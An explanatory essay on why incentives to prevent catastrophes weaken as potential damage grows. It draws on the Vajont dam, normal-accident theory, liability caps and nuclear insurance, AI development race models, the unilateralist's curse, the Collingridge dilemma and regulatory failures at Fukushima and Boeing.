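Information that might have stopped the filling of the lake did not reach those with the power to stop it. SADE obtained the government's permission to fill the lake to 715 metres, above Ghetti's limit, and rejected his advice to extend the tests. According to *Forms of Knowledge and Regimes of Truth* (Catino, 2026), criminal investigators accused SADE of deliberately concealing technical information from ministry officials, and also blamed officials who knew about the tests but failed to ask for the results in time.

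People living by the lake had noticed tremors, cracked walls and tilting trees. A worker at the dam who reported such signs was told, "You are mountain people. What could you possibly understand?" In 1959 the journalist Tina Merlin reported the villagers' fears in the communist newspaper *L'Unità*, and prosecutors charged her with spreading false news to disturb public order. A Milan court acquitted her in November 1960, less than four weeks after the first big rockfall. Bianchizza and Frigerio (2013) argue in *Domination of or Adaptation to Nature?* that the region's main newspaper would never have printed such a story, because SADE was one of its owners.

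The villagers were right that the slope was dangerous, but they had no power to stop the filling of the reservoir. They did not foresee everything. Catino points out that Merlin's articles before the disaster described the dam breaking or water flooding the village of Erto, never a wave passing over an intact dam.

In many accounts, including Bianchizza and Frigerio's, SADE raised the water to prove that the dam worked and complete its sale to ENEL. Catino gives strong evidence against this. The law based SADE's compensation, 122.85 billion lire for the whole company, on its average share price from 1959 to 1961. Only 283 million lire of state subsidy still depended on testing the dam, and after nationalisation ENEL would have received that money.

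Catino is too generous to the engineers in concluding that they made mistakes while facing a real scientific puzzle, and that none of the experts had predicted how fast the rock would move. At Pontesei, people had taken the first small movements for a slow, shallow slide, but the landslide had been very fast and had sent water over the dam. According to Armiero, Penta himself thought in 1960 that a sudden, massive collapse of Monte Toc was possible.

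Given what SADE knew in 1961, its decision to refill the lake was debatable, but going above 700 metres in 1963 is much harder to defend. That exceeded the limit set by the company's own tests, which had used landslides far smaller than the one Müller described. Nobody had set up a warning system for the towns below. In 1971 Italy's highest court confirmed sentences of five years for Alberico Biadene, a SADE executive, and three years and eight months for Francesco Sensidoni, a ministry engineer. A pardon took three years off each sentence.

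Money may still have mattered, even without a rush to sell. The dam was complete, or nearly so, by the time anyone understood the danger, an example of the Collingridge dilemma. Suppose a dam costs 100 million to build and will earn 130 million. Before construction, an expected accident loss of more than 30 million makes it a bad investment. Once the 100 million is spent, the owner gains by carrying on unless the expected loss is more than 130 million. So even a perfectly rational owner will accept an expected loss over four times as large after building as before.

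In an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw (1976), business students put more money into a failing division of a company if they had made the earlier decision to fund it. Large and dangerous installations tend to be expensive, so accepting a warning about one can mean losing a lot of money. In that respect, the problem Turner described, of warnings going unheard, also gets worse as the possible damage increases.

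### Are some accidents inevitable?

Better management could have prevented the Vajont and Challenger disasters. But the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some technologies even the best management will eventually fail. He meant systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways operators neither expect nor quickly understand, and tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. In such a system, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody planned for and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

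Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the supply. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make such accidents more likely by adding parts that interact. Managers also face a dilemma, because complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control.

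In Perrow's theory, the damage an accident could do does not affect how often accidents happen, but it matters for deciding which accident-prone technologies are worth keeping. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The theory does not cover every disaster. Perrow classed dams as fairly simple systems, and at both Vajont and NASA people had identified the fatal weakness beforehand.

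In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. They observed American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which were complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents. Roberts proposed calling an organisation "high-reliability" if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

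These organisations treat small errors as signs of a wider problem, train constantly and check one another's work. In an emergency, the person who knows most takes over, whatever their rank. A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. His commanders diverted all the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a formal ceremony. At Vajont, by contrast, the worker who reported that the mountain was moving was mocked.

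Perrow's supporters and his opponents can each explain almost any safety record. His supporters can say that a safe organisation has not had its accident yet, and his opponents can say that an organisation that had an accident was not reliable enough. The Berkeley group also chose organisations because they had done well, so it is hard to tell whether those organisations' habits kept them safe.

A fair test would rate many systems for complexity and coupling in advance, follow them for years, and compare accident rates among those that were equally well managed. Perrow would be right if the complex, tightly coupled systems had a minimum accident rate that better management could not lower, and his critics would be right if management explained most of the difference in accident rates and the rate kept falling as management improved.

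Nobody has run the full test, but there are partial ones. Frederick Wolf (2001) compared American oil refineries and found more accidental releases at the more complex ones, as Perrow would expect. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a long series of near-misses in the American nuclear arsenal, though it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station in Greenland. It had been circling the station as a backup in case the station lost contact. If the bomber had hit the station, commanders might have mistaken the silence for a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, though a defender of the arsenal could reply that the safeguards worked every time.

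The best evidence for the Berkeley group is that meltdown risk at American reactors fell a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, even though the reactors remained just as complex and tightly coupled. Good management can evidently make accidents much rarer, whether or not it can keep doing so indefinitely. That is enough for most technologies, but it may not be enough when nobody could recover from a mistake, unless the risk keeps falling.

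The methods of high-reliability organisations are also hardest to apply where the damage would be greatest. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands planes many times a day and learns at once when something goes wrong, whereas SADE's engineers filled their lake to 710 metres only once. Caution is expensive too, and none of the organisations the Berkeley group first studied faced a cheaper rival. The navy and the air traffic controllers were part of the government, and Diablo Canyon belonged to a regulated monopoly.

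## Why do private incentives for caution fall short as possible damage grows?

Most companies, unlike a navy or a regulated monopoly, lose business when caution makes them slower or more expensive than their rivals. They still have private reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy a costly plant and drive customers away. But some of the damage is usually external harm, which falls on people other than those who decide and profit. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms have even less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

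The usual legal answer is to make the company pay its victims. If it expects to pay for all the damage, it has as much reason to prevent the accident as they do. This works only while the company can afford to pay that much.

### Damage that a company cannot pay for

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed how this weakens the motive for care. Someone who owns $30,000 loses the same amount whether the court awards $30,000 or $100,000, so the extra $70,000 has no effect on their behaviour. A company in this position chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

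x + p(x) × min(D, A)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, D is the damage and A is the company's assets.

Suppose A is 1,000 and p(x) = 0.1e^(−x/10), with all amounts in millions of dollars. If the company spends nothing on care, the chance of an accident is 10%, and each extra $10 million cuts it by about 63%. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would do best to spend x = 10 ln(D/100). The chance of an accident would then be 10/D, so the expected damage would stay at $10 million however large D became. When liability is capped at A, the company spends no more than about $23 million on care, and the chance of an accident stays at 1%.

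| Damage from an accident ($ million) | Care under full liability | Expected damage | Care with liability capped at assets | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 10 | 23 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 10 | 23 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 69 | 10 | 23 | 1,000 |

In the last row, spending another $46 million on care would prevent $990 million of expected damage. The company won't spend it, because its own expected losses would fall by only $9.9 million.

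The constant $10 million in the third column depends on the formula chosen for p(x). If extra care brought smaller returns, expected damage would rise even under full liability. Care would stop increasing under other formulas too, for any company concerned only with its own money, because once D exceeds A, a larger D costs it nothing more. The example also assumes that courts always find the company liable, that care affects how likely an accident is but not how bad, and that the company is indifferent to risk. Shavell assumed that spending on care does not reduce the assets available to victims. Dropping that assumption lowers the best x in this example only from 23.0 to 22.9.

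The legal rule matters more. The example uses strict liability, under which the company pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. With the cap, taking too little care costs the company $33 million ($23 million on care and $10 million in expected payments), so it will meet any legal standard that costs less than that. This keeps it fully careful until D reaches about $2.7 billion. Beyond that point, it saves money by breaking the rule and going back to spending $23 million on care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, so negligence does not always work better.

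A cap also encourages companies to start dangerous projects. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility could never lose more than it owns.

The problem should matter less for very rich companies, but they can put a dangerous activity into a small subsidiary. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. Shavell thought it would help if courts held the parent company responsible, where the parent has money and can control the subsidiary. Even then, the parent could pay damages only up to the value of its assets.

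### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

A government can require companies to insure against all the damage they might do. If insurers can see how careful a company is and set its premium accordingly, the company will choose the right amount of care, because every improvement makes its insurance cheaper. If they can't, the requirement makes things worse, because a fully insured company gains nothing from care when its premium doesn't depend on its behaviour. In the example, the chance of an accident would rise from 1% to 10%. Insurers can check that a plant has installed a safety device far more easily than they can check how well it trains its operators.

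The premium might also stop the company from operating. If D is $10 billion and the company takes no care, a fair premium would be $1 billion, which is all the company owns. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell warns that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets even when their activity is worthwhile.

Insurers also limit how much damage they will cover. An American nuclear site can buy at most $500 million of liability cover, which cost the average site about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed to encourage private investment in reactors, requires each site to buy that cover and makes the whole industry share any further costs, up to a limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, as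 it stood in August 2026, owners must contribute up to $158 million for each large reactor, at no more than $24.7 million a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total available for each accident at about $16.3 billion, based on 95 reactors and including a possible 5% surcharge. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify a source for the money.

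Suppose an accident at one reactor used up the full $16.3 billion. Its owner would owe about $166 million, or 1% of the total, the same as the owner of every other reactor. The owner would also lose the reactor, which is a much stronger reason for care. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, a tiny part of the accident's total cost, which is $11 billion in Hakner's list. But a reactor's value does not depend on how many people live downwind, so the risk of losing it does not give the owner more reason for care when more people could be harmed. Sharing the bill does give each owner a reason to want the others to be careful.

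Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy. They point to Fukushima, where damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident at three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters reply that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims less, and later. They have a good case, because owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. At Three Mile Island, insurers also quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The scheme is better at compensating victims than at making owners careful. In 2024 Congress extended it to 2065. Limits elsewhere can be far lower. Argentina's is $80 million, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026), with unlimited public funds once the insurance runs out.

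### Charging for near misses, and liability for AI

A company that could never pay for a catastrophe could still pay extra for a smaller accident. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposed in 2024 that courts be allowed to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm done, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse.

In the earlier example, suppose the company with $1 billion has 20 near misses for every catastrophe, and that care prevents both in the same proportion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the company would avoid paying $9 billion of it. A penalty of $450 million for each near miss would make up for this, because 20 × $450 million is $9 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the penalty would have to be almost $5 billion, which the company could not pay. For a penalty the company could afford to be large enough,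 near misses would have to be at least 99 times as common as catastrophes.

Large penalties also give companies a reason to hide near misses. Losing that information could be serious, since the nuclear industry seems to have learned a lot from its own near misses. Weil's proposal would probably work best for accidents that outsiders can see, with protection for companies that report less visible ones.

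In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in one AI model that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurance normally works because most customers have no claim in a given year, so it fails if one widely used model can harm many of them together. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

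Governments have done little to fill the gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, but they apply only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Even under those rules, companies will be unable to pay more in damages than they own.

### Races between developers

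A company that wants to be careful may fear losing to a less careful competitor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that if every company cuts its safety work to get ahead, all of them may take more risk than they wanted without changing their relative positions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this idea into a simple mathematical model. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

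Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they stay at complete safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win and so expects to lose less by cutting its safety.

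The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2. With these values, skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More rivals and more information generally raise the risk here, but there are exceptions. When teams know only their own skill, those with little skill take the most risk. If skill matters enough, adding teams makes the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak one. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

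In the model, only harm to the teams themselves makes them more careful. Enmity, e, is the loss from coming second relative to the loss from a disaster. If a disaster became ten times as bad for the teams, e would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the risk with five teams who know everyone's skill would fall from 67% to 12%. If it became ten times as bad only for other people, nothing in the model would change, just as damage above A does not affect how careful Shavell's company is.

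The finding about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker state sometimes wins. States compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, but they cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close. The first effect is usually larger, so public information is safer than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

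Armstrong and his co-authors also had each team choose its safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. If capability runs ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. Both firms race if this risk is low. If it is high, they slow down without any government forcing them to, because each wants to survive. In between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, since a firm that cheats gains a bigger lead before its rival responds.

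This is the best argument that private incentives can grow along with danger. But the firms respond to the chance of losing their own profits, and they can't lose more than everything they have. Two disasters that would each bankrupt a firm give it the same reason for caution, even if one would kill a thousand times as many people.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. In his model, three AI companies race through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule bound all three and served only their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. When only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. Six American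 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan doubts it will slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no penalties or speed limit.

Less evidence exists about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. A laboratory game is much simpler than a real industry, but the result suggests that a trailing company may be more dangerous than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, likewise finds that a trailing state may use a risky technology before making it safe, especially if the rivals are very hostile to each other.

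In Gan's model, the race would end if every company published its discoveries immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. But publication also lets many more people use a discovery, and one of them may use it badly.

### Many people who can act alone

Even people who care only about the common good can cause this problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can go ahead with a project that affects everyone. Each member judges its value separately and sometimes makes a mistake. If the project is harmful and each of N members has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

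1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of ten members has a 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is about 40%. With fifty members, it is 92%. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win an auction and pay too much. These figures assume that members make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty study, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 5%.

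In 1859 Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent case involving an AI technique for copying an artist's style. Google published a paper on the technique but withheld the code for fear of misuse. One person rebuilt the code in 11 days and released it publicly.

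Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, though this may be impossible if the evidence is dangerous. They can allow for the curse in their own judgement by asking how good the project would look if everyone else had decided against it. Or they can let the group decide, by following existing laws, appointing one person to choose or holding a vote. If the ten members each had a 5% chance of error and needed a majority to go ahead, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 40% to about three in a million, again assuming their mistakes are independent.

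Deciding who should vote is harder. People who thought the project was a bad idea may never have learned how to carry it out, so a vote among those able to act will lean towards acting. Bostrom and colleagues mention the case for including everyone the project would affect, but leave the question open.

Deferring to the group can also block good acts. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, lists people who did great good by ignoring the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and his co-authors raise the same objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They admit that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, but reply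 that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often so hostile to dissent that a bias towards action was useful.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong adds that institutions already deal with much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug should usually pass it on to later trials, which exist to catch the harm. He thinks the curse matters most for new or poorly regulated technologies and for disasters that are very unlikely but very large. People have little experience of such disasters, so their estimates differ widely and the most optimistic is likely to be far too optimistic. In those cases p rises along with the possible damage.

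The objection is strongest for acts that would have harmed few people if they had failed. For example, if Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily. The objection is much weaker for a project that could kill millions.

Requiring everyone's agreement can also stop good projects, because the same formula applies to vetoes. If ten people can each block a good project and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, someone will block it about 40% of the time. That is too often for most projects, but it may be acceptable when a mistake would be catastrophic and permanent. The essay's list includes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. A rule that let any one person stop a nuclear launch, but let nobody order one alone, would still have allowed him to make that decision.

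## Why do governments act too late or wrongly?

Governments can require precautions that companies have too little reason to take on their own. To do this well, officials must understand a danger while the technology is still easy to change, but they rarely can.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows which changes it needs, and once the harm is clear, its owners fight to keep it as it is. For example, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the early 1950s, but American carmakers did not widely fit catalytic converters until their 1975 models, when the country had more than 100 million cars.

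According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, formal assessments of new technologies and their environmental effects have rarely guided decisions in advance, and have often become mere paperwork. People can usually foresee a technology's benefits, which come soon and go to particular buyers and owners, while its harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and spread over everyone. Political pressure also affects how officials treat uncertainty. For example, when nobody knows how many fish a fishery can safely yield, officials tend to accept the more optimistic estimates.

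Collingridge thought governments should expect to be wrong. He wanted them to prefer technologies whose faults show quickly and cost little to correct, and to keep alternatives available. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but pay less attention to the rest of his work.

Flexibility usually costs something. Suppose a government can build one large power station for $100 million or ten small ones for $12 million each. The small ones cost $20 million more in total, but the government can build one first and stop if the design is faulty. If p is the chance of a fault that makes the design useless, the large station wastes an average of $100p million. Building one small station first wastes an average of $12p million on faulty designs and adds an average of $20(1 − p) million for sound ones.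 The small stations are therefore cheaper on average when p is above about 18.5%.

Suppose the fault also harms the public, in proportion to the capacity built. If the large station would do $100 million of damage, starting small is better once p passes about 10%. If it would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 2%. The case for reversible decisions therefore gets stronger as the potential damage rises. But this assumes that the fault appears while only one small station is running. If it took twenty-five years to appear, as the evidence against DDT did, all ten stations would have it.

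In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge listed the signs of an inflexible technology: large units, long construction times, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. The builders of such a project learn little about whether it works until they have spent most of the money. Collingridge and Margetts argue that large government computing projects can fit this description, using Britain's social security system as their example. Large dams fit it too. In *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 245 of them. On average, the dams cost almost twice the original estimate, and eight in ten finished late.

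A large, slow project can still be the safer choice. Nuclear power stations have every feature on Collingridge's list, yet the coal plants they could have replaced were killing thousands of Americans a year. Small, cheap products can also do lasting harm. Consumers could easily stop buying spray cans, but nobody could remove the gases from the atmosphere. A government therefore has to ask separately whether it can abandon an investment and whether anyone can undo the harm.

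### What voters reward

Even when officials understand a danger, preventing it may not help them win elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by combining county results from the US presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of natural disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They estimated how each kind of spending in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party, allowing for each county's usual voting and the national mood that year.

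Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. One extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness spending nonetheless prevented far more damage than it cost. A 1% increase, costing about $6.7 million over two presidential terms, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next term. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7 of damage in one term, or about $15 over the life of the investment. In 2000, spending another $1 per person would have cost $291 million and brought a net gain of about $4.07 billion.

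These figures are rough, with a margin of error running from about $1.60 to $13 of prevented damage per dollar in a single term. The next project would probably achieve less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even at the bottom of that range, preparedness prevents more damage than it costs.

The study calls voters myopic, but impatience alone does not explain its results. Spending just before an election had about the same effect as spending over the previous three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris.

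In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted government also chose prevention. Survey respondents don't have to pay for what they support, but ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other ballot measures did.

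Both studies could be right, because people may want prevention and still not reward a president for a flood wall they have never heard of. Gilens and colleagues suggest that relief gets more publicity because it follows a newsworthy disaster, and they cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If poor information is the problem, informing voters may work better than shielding officials from them. Informing voters may be harder for new technologies than for floods, since they often have no earlier disaster from which to judge what prevention is worth.

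### Regulators who depend on the regulated

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in 2012 that the accident was "manmade". The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company.

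The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific order. In 1993, another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had asked the power companies themselves to write the justification for not preparing for a long power failure. The agency also failed to pass on American measures, drawn up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that might have prevented the accident.

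A separate government inquiry found that TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the height the plant was designed to withstand. Managers doubted the calculation and asked for more study. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Companies could have acted on such warnings, as the owner of the Tokai nuclear plant, farther down the coast, did. It raised a protective wall after the regional government published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The 2011 tsunami was higher than the old wall but lower than the new one. Water still got through a part that workers had not finished sealing, but two of the three emergency generators kept running.

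The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depended on a company in a different way. It has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. A committee of the House of Representatives examined how this worked for the Boeing 737 MAX, after crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

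In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The committee's 2020 report found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, though some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of it.

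Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported possible undue pressure.

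FAA officials also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, they calculated that without a fix the software could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. On other safety questions, FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

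Knowing the outcome can make these decisions look worse than they were, but much of the evidence in the two cases dates from before the accidents. Regulators may still have good reason to rely on companies. Manufacturers often understand their machines best, and flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated some of its checks. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who could act on its behalf. Delegation is dangerous when an employee's career depends on the project they are checking and no independent person has access to the same information.

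### When an agency judges itself

The conflict of interest is even more direct when an agency runs the dangerous project itself. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the law professor Johnson (2016) examines a particle collider that Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, started in 2000. Critics feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could destroy the Earth. One model used in the laboratory's safety review put the chance of such a disaster at no more than one in 10,000, which the reviewers considered a comfortable margin. A later version lowered the limit to one in 100,000.

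American agencies that regulate private companies often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone equals more than 700,000 deaths on average. The model gave only an upper limit on the risk, so the true risk may have been far smaller. Still, the comparison shows that the laboratory accepted weak reassurance about its own experiment.

Johnson gives several reasons to expect this. An agency's staff get most of the benefit from a project, but the whole public shares the risk. Agencies want to survive, and employees who raise awkward questions can damage their careers. In 1957 the head of Brookhaven's physics department wrote that he would keep people off an earlier accelerator if their temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good they were at physics.

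American courts have offered little protection. In 1997 opponents of NASA's Cassini spacecraft, which carried plutonium, sued to stop its launch. They lost because the judge could decide only whether NASA had considered the risks, not whether the launch was too dangerous. Johnson wants courts to rule on the danger itself. A judge doesn't need to understand particle physics to notice that everyone who assessed an experiment stood to gain from it, though a federal appeals court argued in 1987, in a case about nuclear tests, that judges were "ill-equipped" to assess such dangers.

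Having two conflicting jobs can also compromise an agency. When a new cattle disease, BSE, appeared in Britain in the 1980s, one ministry was responsible for both animal health and the interests of farming. The International Risk Governance Council's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) uses the epidemic to illustrate several of 23 common failures in handling risk. Scientists could not rule out danger to people, but officials repeatedly assured the public that British beef was safe. Concern for the industry delayed a ban on feeding cattle the remains of other animals by five weeks, and officials barely enforced a ban on putting risky offal in human food. The agriculture ministry and the health department also communicated poorly. By September 2009 the human form of the disease had killed 165 people.

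The council's list of 23 failures is so long that almost any disaster will seem to fit it afterwards, so it explains little by itself. It is more useful as a set of questions to ask beforehand. The BSE case suggests asking whether anyone enforces the rules, whether one body has clear responsibility, and whether officials admit what they don't know. The list also includes overreacting to a warning, which can be as much a mistake as ignoring one.

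### When caution costs lives

Regulators have reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, because people harmed by a bad drug are usually easier to identify than people who died waiting for a good one. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approval brought benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years, which leaves a net gain of at least 84,000.

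Much of the earlier delay came from a shortage of staff, not from strict standards, but standards can also be too strict. The FDA usually accepts about a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will be approved. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm from wrong approvals against the harm from wrong rejections. They calculated that the best limit would be at least 23.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and at most 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

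The fees that reduce delay also make the FDA partly dependent on the companies it regulates, which can create some of the same pressure that weakened oversight at Boeing.

### When governments succeed

Governments still manage many dangerous technologies well. Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators used five strategies, though seldom all of them together.

| Strategy | Example | Limitation |
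|---|---|---|
| Protect against the worst outcome | Nuclear plants had emergency cooling systems to stop a leak from causing a meltdown | Nobody can contain damage to the atmosphere |
| Err on the side of caution | The United States banned most fluorocarbon spray cans without direct evidence of harm | Caution is harder when it is expensive, as with fossil fuels |
| Test in advance | In the early 1950s engineers deliberately let water boil in small reactors and found that they stayed stable | A test meltdown would show only one of many possible accidents |
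| Set priorities | Officials looked first at chemicals that were widely produced, reached many people or resembled known causes of cancer | Some dangers will escape attention |
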